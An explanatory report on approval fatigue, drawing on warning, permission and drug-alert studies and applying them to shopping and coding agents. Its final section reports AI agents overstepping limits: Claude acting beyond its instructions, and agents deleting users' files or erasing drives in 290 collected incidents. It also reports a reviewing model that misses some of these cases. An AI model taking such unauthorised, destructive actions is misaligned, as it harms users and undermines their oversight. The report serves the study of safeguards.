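Agents add to this problem by placing wrong orders, which count as conversions until someone returns them. If 40 of 1,000 agent orders are wrong and a confirmation prompt catches a quarter of them, it stops 10 wrong orders. Suppose it also leads 50 people to drop orders that matched their request, either because they missed the notification or because they saw the total and changed their minds. The seller sees 60 lost sales. Buyers gain from the 10 stopped mistakes and lose from the missed notifications. They probably also gain when they change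 their minds, but the seller can't tell those cases from missed notifications.

To separate these effects, a company could give a budget without prompts to a random selection of the users who ask for one and keep the prompt for the others. It would then have to follow both groups for several months and compare what they kept and returned, how much they paid and whether they would buy the same things again. Stripe and OpenAI could both do this if they introduce the pre-approval they have announced.

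## Do people read the warnings and consent dialogs they click through?

The closest available evidence on whether people check what they approve comes from studies of browser warnings, app permissions and cookie notices. These studies measured how often people dismiss the screens, how long they look at them and how their attention changes over several weeks. The main ones date from 2009 to 2019, and browser makers have since replaced some of the warnings studied. The results vary widely. In 2013, Firefox users clicked through 7% of warnings about malicious software, while Chrome users clicked through 70% of warnings about a site's identity.

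### Three reasons to tap without reading

A shopper who approves trail shoes in size 40 by mistake may have stopped noticing the confirmation screen, decided that reading it isn't worth the time, or been thinking only about getting the shoes. These causes call for different remedies.

According to *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018), people habituate to warnings because the brain builds a mental model of a screen on first sight and automatically compares later screens with it. If they match, people rely on the model and look less closely. They pay more attention again when a screen differs from the model, or when they see a familiar screen after a break, during which the model fades.

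In their appendix, Vance and colleagues distinguish habituation from habit. A habit, such as putting a finger on the sensor when a payment screen appears, is a learned action that people perform automatically on a cue because it brings a reward. Habituation affects attention and needs no reward. A shopper could have both problems at once, overlooking the item's size while putting a finger on the sensor out of habit.

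People may also ignore warnings for good reasons. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that following security advice usually takes users more effort than it saves them. By his rule, a precaution is worthwhile only if the effort it takes is less than Δp × H, where Δp is the reduction in the chance of harm and H is the size of the harm. Suppose an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim loses 10 hours. A daily precaution that stopped the attack completely would save users time overall only if it took less than about one second.

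The third possibility is that the screen is unrelated to what the person is trying to do. Someone installing an app wants the app, and a list of permissions is in the way, so they might not read the list even the first time.

| What changes | If people are habituated | If people have learned that prompts rarely matter | If the main task holds their attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone sees the screen for the first time | They look at it | They look at it, unless similar screens have wasted their time before | They may miss it |
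| The same screen keeps appearing | Attention falls, even if many of the warnings are justified | Attention falls only if the screen rarely proves useful | Attention stays low |
| The person has a day without prompts | Attention partly recovers | Little effect | Little effect |
| The layout changes but the accuracy doesn't | Attention recovers | Little effect | Little effect, unless the new layout interrupts the task |
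| More of the prompts concern a real problem | Little effect | Attention rises | Little effect |

Habituation and learning can overlap. Neuroscientists disagree about why the brain responds less to repeated images. Some attribute it to local fatigue in the neurons, and others to the brain's expectation of what it will see. The appendix cites research suggesting that both contribute. If expectation contributes, habituation is partly a form of prediction and is not sharply distinct from learning.

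### Android permissions: reading the reviews instead

In 2011, Android showed a list of an app's permissions on the last page before installation. Felt, Ha and colleagues (*Android Permissions*, 2012) asked 308 Android users online what they had looked at before their most recent download. 17.5% said permissions, while 71% said some kind of review.

People may overstate how careful they are, so the team also watched 25 users at a coffee shop. The researchers introduced themselves as computer science students and didn't mention security. They asked each person to find and install a coupon app for shopping on their own phone while thinking aloud. After participants passed the permissions page, the researchers asked what had been on it.

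Of the 24 participants whose attention could be classified, 4 had looked at the permissions, 10 knew the list existed but hadn't looked, and 10 didn't know it existed. But 22 of the full group of 25 considered user reviews, which help people choose an app. This fits well with the explanation that people attend to what helps with their main task.

Habituation or learning probably contributed too. Three of the ten who knew about the list said they used to read it but had stopped. Permission warnings appeared for about 90% of apps at the time. One participant used to worry when apps requested her location, but gradually stopped worrying because so many did.

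Most people wouldn't have understood the permissions list even if they had read it. In the online survey, 8 of 302 respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions allowed. Nearly a third of those asked about the permission to place phone calls thought it let an app charge purchases to their credit card. Such screens still help a minority, even when most people skip them. In the coffee-shop study, 20% of people could describe a specific time when permissions had led them to cancel an installation.

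### Browser warnings: the same people, very different rates

Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, used a much larger dataset of about 25.4 million warnings, mostly from May and June 2013. The data came from the anonymous usage statistics that Chrome and Firefox collect from users who agree to share them. For each type of warning, they calculated the click-through rate, the share of warnings that users dismissed to continue to the site.

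| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing (a fake site that steals passwords) | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate error | 33.0% | 70.2% |

A certificate is digital proof of a website's identity. A browser shows an error if the certificate has expired, names a different site or comes from an issuer the browser doesn't trust. Either an attacker intercepting the connection or a careless website owner can cause this error.

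Nearly all the malware and phishing warnings were correct, so the share of people who turned back is close to the share of real threats avoided. About 93% turned back at malware warnings in Firefox and 77% did in Chrome, so people can't have been ignoring every warning.

The click-through rate for certificate errors is harder to interpret. In 2009, Herley concluded that, as far as he could determine, practically all certificate errors were false alarms. Phishing sites mostly didn't use certificates, so they didn't trigger the error, and he found no evidence that a certificate error had ever saved a user from harm. If nearly all of these errors were still false alarms in 2013, many of the Chrome users who clicked through made the right decision. Akhawe and Felt couldn't tell which errors were false, so their 70.2% rate includes both sensible dismissals and any dangerous ones.

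People mostly heeded the warnings that were usually right and more often dismissed those that were usually wrong, which supports Herley. But the warnings also differed in wording and appearance, and many users had no way of knowing how accurate each type was.

Chrome users dismissed certificate errors twice as often as Firefox users, a gap that the accuracy of the warnings can't easily explain. Part of it comes from how often each browser repeated a warning. By default, Firefox remembered that a user had accepted a site's certificate, while Chrome asked on every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of someone who leaves one site after a warning but visits another nine times despite its warning. That person's click-through rate would be 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome.

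Chrome also blocked some sensitive sites, such as PayPal, without letting the user continue. People might have heeded these warnings, and leaving them out could account for up to 15 points of the 37-point gap. The Firefox figure comes from only 10,976 certificate warnings, all shown to users of pre-release versions. Chrome's repeated questions may also have made people less attentive, but we can't separate that effect from the other causes with this data.

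Other details suggest that some users did read the warnings. In Chrome, which explained the problem on the main warning, people dismissed 81.8% of errors about an untrusted issuer but only 57.4% of those about an expired certificate. In Firefox, people who opened the final dialog unticked the box for remembering their choice 21.3% of the time, so some evidently still had doubts about the site.

People who left a site took longer to decide than people who clicked through the warning. In Chrome, 47% of those who clicked through did so within 1.5 seconds, while the same share of those who left took 3.5 seconds. People dismissed the most common error, an untrusted issuer, fastest. About half of its click-throughs came within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. Akhawe and Felt interpret this as warning fatigue. Habituation would produce this pattern, but so would learning,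 because the most common error is also the one people have most often dismissed without harm.

Extra clicks didn't seem to make people reconsider. Chrome users needed two clicks to bypass a malware or phishing warning and Firefox users needed one, yet Chrome users bypassed the warnings more often. About 85% of people who reached the last dialog of Firefox's certificate warning confirmed it. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people make one decision about a warning, and that further steps rarely change it. They didn't design the study to test this, but the results are a reason to doubt that a fingerprint check makes a shopper read the order.

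In earlier laboratory studies, people heeded warnings less often, which Akhawe and Felt attribute partly to the setting. In a 2006 experiment by Dhamija and colleagues, 15 of 22 participants quickly clicked through a certificate warning, and only one person could later describe its contents. But in a similar study by Sotirakopoulos and colleagues, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

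People were also less likely to continue past a warning when they were using their own passwords. In a 2007 study by Schechter and colleagues, 57 people logged in to a bank's website. Overall, 53% continued past the warning, compared with 36% of those using their own passwords. People spending their own money may therefore check more carefully than participants in a role-play.

### What repetition does over days and weeks

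Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues at Brigham Young University used brain scans to study how people respond to seeing the same warning repeatedly. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* reports that activity in the brain's visual processing areas dropped sharply at only the second exposure, and by smaller amounts after that.

Vance and colleagues then scanned 15 people on five consecutive days while tracking their eyes. Each day participants saw 160 images of security warnings mixed with 100 images of ordinary software, for three seconds each, and rated how severe the content was. Half of the warnings looked the same every time, and the rest varied in appearance.

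Participants' eyes stopped at an average of 9.1 points on a warning on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth, a drop of about 19%. Attention recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline. In *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017) also report from a five-day scanning study that habituation persists over a working week.

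The scans measure attention well but are weak evidence of how people decide, because participants lay in a scanner, saw far more warnings than people see in a normal day and risked nothing by looking away. The same team therefore ran a field experiment, which resembles a shopping agent's prompts more closely than any other study here.

The researchers built an app store that looked unconnected to their study. For three weeks, students had to choose, install and rank three apps each weekday on their own Android phones. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The study's rules forbade four: charging purchases to the user's credit card, deleting photos, recording audio at any time and selling browsing data. The students had to pass a quiz on these rules before they started, and the researchers warned them in the instructions that they might lose course credit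 if they reviewed too many dangerous apps.

The analysis covers 102 students, who saw 7,248 permission lists, or almost five each per weekday. Of these lists, 2,695 contained a forbidden permission. Students were supposed to refuse those apps, so the refusal rate directly measures how often they caught a forbidden permission.

At the start, the students refused 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, they refused 64% overall. Those who always saw the same layout refused 55%, while those whose permission lists kept changing in appearance refused 76%.

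The statistical model gives a sense of the speed of the decline. For the group with the unchanging layout, and leaving aside the effect of breaks, the log-odds of refusing a risky app were

ln(p / (1 − p)) = 2.082 − 0.027n

where p is the probability of refusing and n is the number of permission lists the student had already seen. A student who had seen none would refuse about 89% of the time. After 26 lists this falls to 80%, and after 71, roughly the average number each student saw, to 54%.

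The students had shown in the quiz that they knew the rules, so ignorance doesn't explain the decline. They may have learned that the apps were harmless, since nothing bad happened to anyone who installed one. But learning can't easily explain the 21-point difference between the two groups, which had the same rules, the same harmless outcomes and the same mix of safe and risky apps. Only the appearance of the lists differed, so the gap is the best evidence here for habituation as a separate cause. The smaller drop in the group with changing layouts, from 87% to 76%, could reflect learning, boredom or students hurrying through a daily chore.

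A break of a day or more from permission lists also seemed to roughly double the odds that a student would refuse a risky app. The estimate is imprecise and would fall just short of statistical significance in a standard two-sided test.

### Inattention that starts on another screen

Users may dismiss even a new shopping agent's first few confirmations if they have already learned to dismiss similar screens. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, showed twelve versions of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. They treated response time and use of the online help as signs of careful thought.

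In Böhme and Köpsell's study, people accepted a consent dialog more blindly the more it looked like a software licence agreement. Polite requests and buttons that stressed a free choice made consent less likely, the opposite of what social psychology would suggest. Böhme and Köpsell argue that years of licence agreements, which users must accept to proceed, had taught people to accept anything similar. They didn't measure how many agreements each person had seen, so this is an inference.

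Two smaller studies support this. In a 2012 experiment by Krol and colleagues, described in Vance and colleagues' review of the field, 81% of participants ignored a warning about a download. Of those, 56% later blamed their daily exposure to warnings in general, but people's own explanations are weak evidence for a process that is supposed to be unconscious. Sunshine and colleagues (2009) observed that people remembered how they had responded to one security warning and responded the same way to others, even when the risk was different.

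All three studies concern inattention that spreads from warnings or legal agreements, but ordinary notifications are far more common. Vance and colleagues cite an analysis of 40,191 Android users who received nearly 26 notifications a day, including emails and messages. If these also reduce attention to payment prompts, an agent provider can't fix the problem by sending fewer prompts of its own. The effect could be weaker, though, because a full-screen approval request resembles a message alert less than security warnings resemble each other.

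Cookie notices became the most familiar consent dialogs in Europe after the EU's data protection regulation of 2018. In *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems*, Machuletz and Böhme (2019) tested these notices on 150 university students in two countries. Students who saw a default button accepted cookies for more purposes than the control group, remembered their choice less well and regretted it more often. People can therefore approve something with little thought.

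*(Un)informed Consent* (2019) tested consent notices on 82,890 visitors to a German online shop over four months, varying the position of the notice, the number of choices and the emphasis on particular buttons. Visitors responded more often to a notice in the lower left part of the screen. A notice's position has nothing to do with privacy, so some of the variation in consent comes from what people happen to see while they shop.

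### What carries over to purchases

A shopper usually wants the item, and the agent's prompt is the only step left before getting it. This resembles the Android case more than the malware case. Malware warnings are rare and signal danger, whereas a confirmation prompt appears for every order, looks the same whether the order is good or bad, and under the earlier assumption is unnecessary 96 times out of 100. In the app store experiment, attention fell even though 37% of the lists contained a forbidden permission. With only 4% of orders wrong, shoppers have less reason to keep looking, so the habit of approving without checking should form more easily.

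Purchase confirmations also keep the same layout while the details change. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested something similar in online experiments, described in a review by Vance and colleagues. After people had seen one dialog many times in quick succession, only 14% immediately recognised that its contents had changed. Showing the dialog more often cut the share who recognised a change to about a third. The wrong shoe size would be a small change in a screen the user has seen dozens of times.

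Purchase prompts should be easier to check, however, because most people understand a price and a shoe size better than Android permissions or certificate errors. People also buy less often than the students installed apps. At three purchases a week, a shopper would take about 24 weeks to see 71 prompts, with days in between for attention to recover. The experiment lasted three weeks and didn't test such a slow pace, so the 54% figure may not apply to that shopper.

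People also find out about mistaken purchases when the wrong item arrives, whereas someone who dismisses a certificate error usually never learns whether it mattered. At the error and catch rates assumed earlier, a person who makes three purchases a week would receive a wrong parcel about every 11 weeks. If people learn from experience, each wrong parcel should make them read confirmations more carefully for a while. Habituation alone wouldn't have this effect, so an agent provider could test for learning by comparing how long users spend on the confirmation screen before and after a wrong delivery.

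Herley's rule gives a rough idea of when reading is worth the time. Suppose careful reading takes 20 seconds and would catch every wrong order, and that returning a wrong item takes 30 minutes. At 4 wrong orders in 100, reading saves an average of 72 seconds per order, more than the 20 seconds it takes. If the agent improves to 1 wrong order in 100, reading saves only 18 seconds, slightly less than it takes. Reading would also take longer than it saves if the error rate stayed at 4 in 100 but a free return took only five minutes.

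The calculation uses an average, but the same prompt may cover very different orders. After approving fifty correct orders of batteries, coffee and socks, the user might next be asked to approve a laptop with the wrong keyboard, and they will check it with whatever attention they have left after the cheap orders.

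## What did repeated alerts do to doctors' attention?

Hospital doctors have the same problem as the shopper who is asked to approve a laptop after approving fifty cheap orders. Their prescribing software interrupts them many times a day, mostly over minor matters but occasionally over something that could kill a patient.

When a doctor enters a drug, dose and schedule, the prescribing software checks the order against a drug database and the patient's record, and shows an alert if it finds a possible problem. Interaction alerts warn of two drugs that are risky together, allergy alerts warn of a drug the patient may react to, and dose alerts warn of an amount that looks too high. The doctor can then cancel the order, change it or confirm it anyway. Confirming it anyway is called an override, and the override rate is the share of alerts that doctors override. Some systems let doctors override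 with a click, while others require a reason or a password for the most dangerous orders.

Van der Sijs was the project leader for a computerized physician order entry system at Erasmus MC, a Dutch university hospital. In *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2009), she reports that after the hospital introduced the system, doctors complained to her about useless alerts and admitted that they often overrode alerts without reading them.

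### How often doctors override alerts

*Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 papers and found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. But doctors in one hospital overrode only 27% of alerts about serious overdoses. A Canadian study found a rate of 35% for alerts about drug interactions, possibly because it counted some interactions under a separate heading for toxicity.

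If sheer volume wore doctors down, override rates should be highest where alerts are most frequent. Six of the studies allow a rough comparison.

| Place | Alerts covered | Alerts per 100 orders | Share overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | Interactions, allergies | 11 | 78% |
| New York | Doses for patients with kidney problems | 11 | 68% |
| Boston | Interactions, allergies | 14 | 94% |
| Birmingham | Interactions, overdoses, unsuitable drugs | 20 | 90% |
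| Montreal | Several kinds | 30 | 55% |
| Amsterdam | Interactions, overdoses, duplicate orders | 36 | 90% |

The table shows no clear relationship, but six studies of different alerts are too few to rule one out.

Doctors also overrode most alerts in later studies. They overrode 92% of 7,098 drug interaction alerts in the hospital studied in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* covers only alerts classed as very severe, and doctors overrode 88.2% of the 38,409 that appeared between 2019 and 2021. Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018) found a lower rate when they watched prescribers at work on three cardiology wards in England for *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*. The prescribers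 overrode 69% of 199 alerts.

### Were the doctors wrong to override?

Doctors have good reasons to override many alerts. A patient may already have taken the flagged drugs together without trouble, or the doctor may plan to monitor the risk with blood tests. In two studies that van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed, experts judged 36.5% and 39% of the alerts to be false alarms. In one of these studies, experts also agreed with 95.6% of doctors' overrides of valid alerts.

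More recent findings are similar. At the hospital with the very severe alerts, pharmacists recommended a change in only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* found that only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. Some of the others added nothing because they concerned real risks that the doctor was already managing.

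These figures measure whether the override was right, not whether the doctor read the alert, so they don't show that doctors were careful. If ten alerts in eleven need no action, a doctor who dismisses all of them unread will be right ten times in eleven.

Other findings suggest that some doctors did miss important alerts. In the New York study, doctors overrode 48% of the dose alerts that reviewers considered correct. In a survey of British general practitioners, 22% admitted to overriding interaction alerts without checking them.

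Few overrides led to harm, however. Three studies in the 2006 review found that patients suffered an adverse event after 2.3%, 2.5% and 6% of overridden alerts. One study estimated that heeding the alert could have prevented an adverse event in 0.8% of overrides, and another found no such cases.

### More reminders, and the same ones again

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested two explanations for why doctors override so many alerts. Doctors might have too much information to sort through, too little of it useful, or repeated alerts might produce something close to habituation.

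The data came from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of health centres in and around New York between January 2010 and June 2013. They received about 326,000 drug interaction and allergy alerts and almost 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines and cancer screening. The typical clinician accepted 19.4% of the reminders. Clinicians accepted under 1% of the drug alerts.

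Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit. This is a relative drop, so a clinician who accepts 20% of reminders would accept 14% with one more per visit and about 10% with two more. The total number of patients and visits made no difference, which suggests the number of reminders per visit mattered more than how busy the clinician was overall.

Acceptance of reminders also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share that were repeats. A reminder counted as a repeat if the same clinician had already seen it for the same patient that year. Repeats made up 26.2% of the typical clinician's reminders and 31.8% of their drug alerts (these two figures are swapped in the abstract). The pattern for drug alerts was similar but statistically uncertain, since acceptance was already close to zero.

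The study compares clinicians with one another, and those who receive more reminders may differ in other ways. One result is hard to explain by alert volume alone. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit were more likely to accept reminders, by a factor of 1.91 for each extra alert. Ancker and colleagues suspect that an unmeasured factor, such as patients taking many drugs, explains this.

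Repeated alerts seem to have been ineffective partly because clinicians had already made up their minds. A doctor who has decided that a patient can safely take two drugs together learns nothing from seeing the alert at every renewal. When clinicians overrode the first reminder for a patient, they overrode later repeats 87.9% of the time, compared with 51.9% when they had accepted the first. For drug alerts, the figures were 99.9% and 58.4%.

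Ancker and colleagues found little sign that responses to reminders decline with time alone. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one of six newly introduced reminders. That reminder was for flu vaccination in patients over 65, many of whom had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. But six reminders are a small sample, and these clinicians typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year, so any loss of attention may have happened before the new ones arrived. In another study that Ancker and colleagues cite, responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

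Ancker and colleagues had more than a million alerts, too many to check for usefulness, so they treated repeats as a rough sign of low value. They relied on the theory that people match their response to how often an alarm proves right, as browser users seemed to do.

### Ranking alerts by severity

Many systems display alerts for mild drug interactions much like alerts for lethal ones. Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*, compared two American teaching hospitals that used the same service to detect interactions. Only one displayed alerts differently according to severity. The study covered 71,350 alerts logged from February 2004 to February 2005.

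Doctors accepted 29% of alerts at the hospital that ranked them and 10% at the other. For the most severe alerts, they accepted 100% and 34%. The software at the first hospital blocked the orders that set off those alerts, so the 100% is weaker evidence that doctors were paying attention. Patient Safety Solutions' *Overriding Alerts…Like Surfin' the Web* (2009) notes that the most severe alerts made up only 0.2% of alerts at that hospital, which would be about 64 of 31,876.

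There were too few blocked orders to explain the overall rise from 10% to 29%. Moderately severe alerts are the more useful comparison, since doctors could still override them. Doctors accepted 29% of these alerts with ranking and 10% without. *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, a slide summarising the results, attributes the difference to less fatigue from fewer interruptions. At the hospital with ranking, doctors also had to take some action on these alerts, which may have raised acceptance. Paterno and colleagues didn't assign doctors to the hospitals at random, so differences in staff or patients could also have contributed.

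Severity labels alone seem to do less. When Van der Sijs added the level of seriousness to the text of alerts at Erasmus MC, doctors were better informed but overrode more alerts. The labels may have made mild alerts easier to dismiss, which would be reasonable. An outpatient study described by Patient Safety Solutions found that clinicians were only slightly more likely to accept high-severity alerts than others.

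Ranking also requires agreement about what is severe. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* (May 2026) compared three databases on the same 130 prescriptions. One found 766 possible interactions and rated 343 "major". Another found about 1,170 and rated 64 "major". A hospital that blocked every "major" interaction would block more than five times as many with the first database as with the second.

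### An alert that blocked the order

If doctors dismiss most alerts, a hospital could stop them from doing so. Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, describe a randomised trial of this approach at two Philadelphia hospitals. The trial concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding much more likely in patients on warfarin.

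The researchers randomly assigned 1,971 clinicians, nearly all of them resident doctors, to two groups. In the control group, a pharmacist phoned clinicians who ordered both drugs, as was already the hospitals' practice. In the other group, an alert blocked the order and stated that prescribing the two together was "completely prohibited" unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. Clinicians could get past the alert by calling the pharmacy, or by recording that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. They recorded that reason for only seven alerts.

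The researchers counted a response as successful if the clinician didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes. That happened after 57% of the 194 blocking alerts, compared with 13.5% of the 148 control-group cases that would have triggered one. Strom and Schinnar describe clinicians who got the blocking alert as 88% less likely to reorder, but that figure appears to be a reduction in odds. The share who reordered was about half as large, at 43% compared with 86.5%. The ten-minute window may understate the effect of a pharmacist's phone call that came later.

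Even this alert seemed to become less effective. The success rate was highest in the first three months and then declined steadily, although the groups still differed at the end.

The university's ethics board stopped the trial after about six of its planned seven months because four patients in the blocking group had not received needed treatment on time. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, never received it to prevent infection. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. Their records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. The board had originally been so confident the alert would work that it questioned whether withholding it from the control group was ethical.

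The blocking alerts involved 52 patients, so about one in thirteen experienced a delay or omission. Strom and Schinnar concluded that the trial couldn't show whether the alert did more good than harm, because nobody had counted how many bleeds it prevented. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, quotes Strom as saying "the intervention worked".

### Switching alerts off

Hospitals can also remove alerts that waste doctors' time. In a study cited by Ancker and colleagues, a children's hospital retired irrelevant interaction alerts, and the share of alerts that pharmacists overrode fell from 93% to 86%.

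It can be hard to agree on which alerts to remove. In *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2008) asked hospital pharmacists and doctors from three specialties about 24 drug interaction alerts that doctors often overrode. They concluded that switching these alerts off throughout the hospital would be problematic, because doctors differed in their knowledge of the drugs and departments differed in how they monitored patients.

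Newer systems try to solve this by using machine learning to predict how each prescriber will respond and hiding alerts accordingly. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a July 2026 review, reports that single-site studies have found this approach feasible, as well as ranking alerts by severity and requiring prescribers to justify overrides. Feasibility is a modest standard, and learning from past responses is risky. If a doctor has been dismissing alerts without reading them, the software could treat that inattention as a preference and hide alerts that mattered.

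Alerts can also come at the wrong time. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, published in February 2026, hospital staff said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it to do something else. One participant wanted a single alert once all the blood test results were back.

Alerts can help even when doctors override most of them. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, an October 2025 review of 69 studies, found that almost all reported better prescribing. Most of those that measured patients' health also reported a benefit, though the blocking trial did not. An alert that doctors override nine times in ten can still be worthwhile if the tenth response prevents a serious error and each override takes a second.

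### From prescriptions to purchases

Medical alerts and purchase confirmations are most clearly alike in that few of them concern a real problem. In some systems, doctors dismissed nearly all alerts, including severe ones, so shoppers could plausibly approve an expensive order without checking it if it looks like all the others.

The findings on repeated alerts also apply to shopping agents, especially when an agent asks twice about the same decision. For instance, a second full confirmation after a shop cancels an order resembles a drug alert at a prescription renewal. The agent could instead show only what has changed, such as the seller and delivery date.

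Ranking prompts by importance seems promising if it interrupts people less often as well as changing how the screen looks. A red border on the prompt for a laptop would probably achieve little if the user still had to approve every pack of batteries. Purchases are easier to rank than medical alerts in one respect, because everyone agrees on an order's price even if they disagree about how bad a mistake would be.

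Like a blocking alert, a purchase prompt can delay an order while the user is away. But a user who is present can get past the prompt with one tap, whereas doctors in the Philadelphia trial usually had to phone a pharmacist. The prompt therefore provides much weaker protection than a blocking alert.

Doctors are trained and professionally accountable for what they prescribe, which should make them more careful than shoppers, so their override rates are discouraging. But training can also make people readier to dismiss advice. In Ancker and colleagues' study, nurse practitioners accepted drug alerts about four times as often as doctors, perhaps because they had less training in pharmacology, although both groups accepted under 1% of them. Similarly, a shopper may defer to the agent when buying an unfamiliar product but trust their own judgement when buying running shoes for the tenth time.

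Shoppers also have a more direct reason to check than doctors do, because a shopper who misses a wrong size usually pays for the mistake, while a doctor who misses an important alert harms the patient. But most mistaken purchases do far less harm than a bleed, so a lower catch rate may be acceptable.

The largest difference is that a drug alert appears because the software has found a specific problem, such as two drugs that cause bleeding together, and the doctor has to decide whether it matters. A purchase prompt appears even when the agent has found nothing wrong, so the shopper has to look for a mistake without knowing whether there is one. This is harder, so the doctors' results may overstate how many wrong orders shoppers would catch. But a doctor who acts on an alert has to change a decision they just made, while a shopper is checking the agent's choice and may find it easier to reject.

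## Do people who approve AI agents' actions keep checking them?

People who use coding agents already approve an agent's actions, much as shoppers would. They give the agent a task, and it edits files and runs commands on their computer, stopping to ask for permission. Like purchase prompts, these requests usually appear when nothing is wrong.

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found approval requests in 15 of the 21 agent systems they examined. One of these, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, used to require approval by default for every file change and shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*. A developer may therefore answer dozens of requests a day, while a shopper may answer three a week.

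### A 97% approval rate

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August 2026. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click by reflex. But if 3 in 100 requests were bad, someone who read every request and refused only the bad ones would also approve 97%.

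Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, a far higher share than for single commands, so they evidently don't approve everything the agent shows them. But a plan probably needs changing more often than a command does, so the gap doesn't measure attention alone.

To measure directly how often people catch a dangerous request, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it.

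Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. They missed about 83% even early on, so most of the failure has some cause other than repetition. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

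For the shopper with 156 orders a year, about six of them wrong, a catch rate of 13.6% would stop less than one wrong order a year, and a rate of 5% would stop about one every three years. Shoppers may do better, since a price and a shoe size are easier to judge than a shell command, and the testers had none of their own work at stake. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, though they didn't know for what, and this should have made them more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it used the study to justify replacing most of these approval requests.

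The replacement is auto mode, in which a separate model reviews the agent's actions and blocks risky ones. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers stopped only six of the commands it let through, so the two together would have caught 943.

Auto mode would probably help less with purchases. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, the reviewing model missed 17%. In most of the cases it missed, it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. Buying trail shoes in size 40 isn't dangerous, so the model would mainly have to judge whether the user had agreed to the purchase.

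### Switching the requests off

Many developers turn off some or all approval requests. As of June 2026, 49.5% of people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Some of these rules allow any command, and others allow any Python program, which is nearly as permissive. Anthropic also found that a quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks off.

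Experienced users are more likely to let an agent act without approving each action. In a study Anthropic published in February 2026, new users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in over 40%, according to a summary posted by CFA UK, the investment professionals' association. Anthropic attributes the rise to "a steady accumulation of trust" in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), as reposted by The Greek Courier. It adds that part of the rise may come from users who want a more independent agent and change the default settings as they get to know it.

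Experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, with the rate rising from 5% to about 9%, according to the personal wiki jc-aiwiki. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes users who stop approving each action but intervene when something looks unusual. If so, they still supervise the agent, but in a different way. Part of the increase may occur simply because users who no longer receive approval requests can't refuse one and have to interrupt instead. A shopper has less chance to interrupt, because a payment takes a moment while a coding session can run for an hour.

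Some of the damage from unsupervised agents appears in public reports. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. In some, the agent erased a whole drive. Of the reports where the outcome was known, 40% involved losses the user couldn't fully recover.

Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 cases. In 80 of them, the user had told the agent to go ahead without asking. In 31, including six of those 80, the approval request didn't include enough information for the user to decide. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

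These reports are therefore weak evidence that people misread prompts, because in most of the 105 cases there was no prompt. They also come from people who chose to publish a problem, so they can't show how often agents cause damage. They do suggest that asking too often can cause a harm that a catch rate doesn't measure. A shopper who tires of approving batteries may switch to pre-approval as soon as a wallet offers it, and then the agent won't ask about the laptop either, unless its price exceeds a limit.

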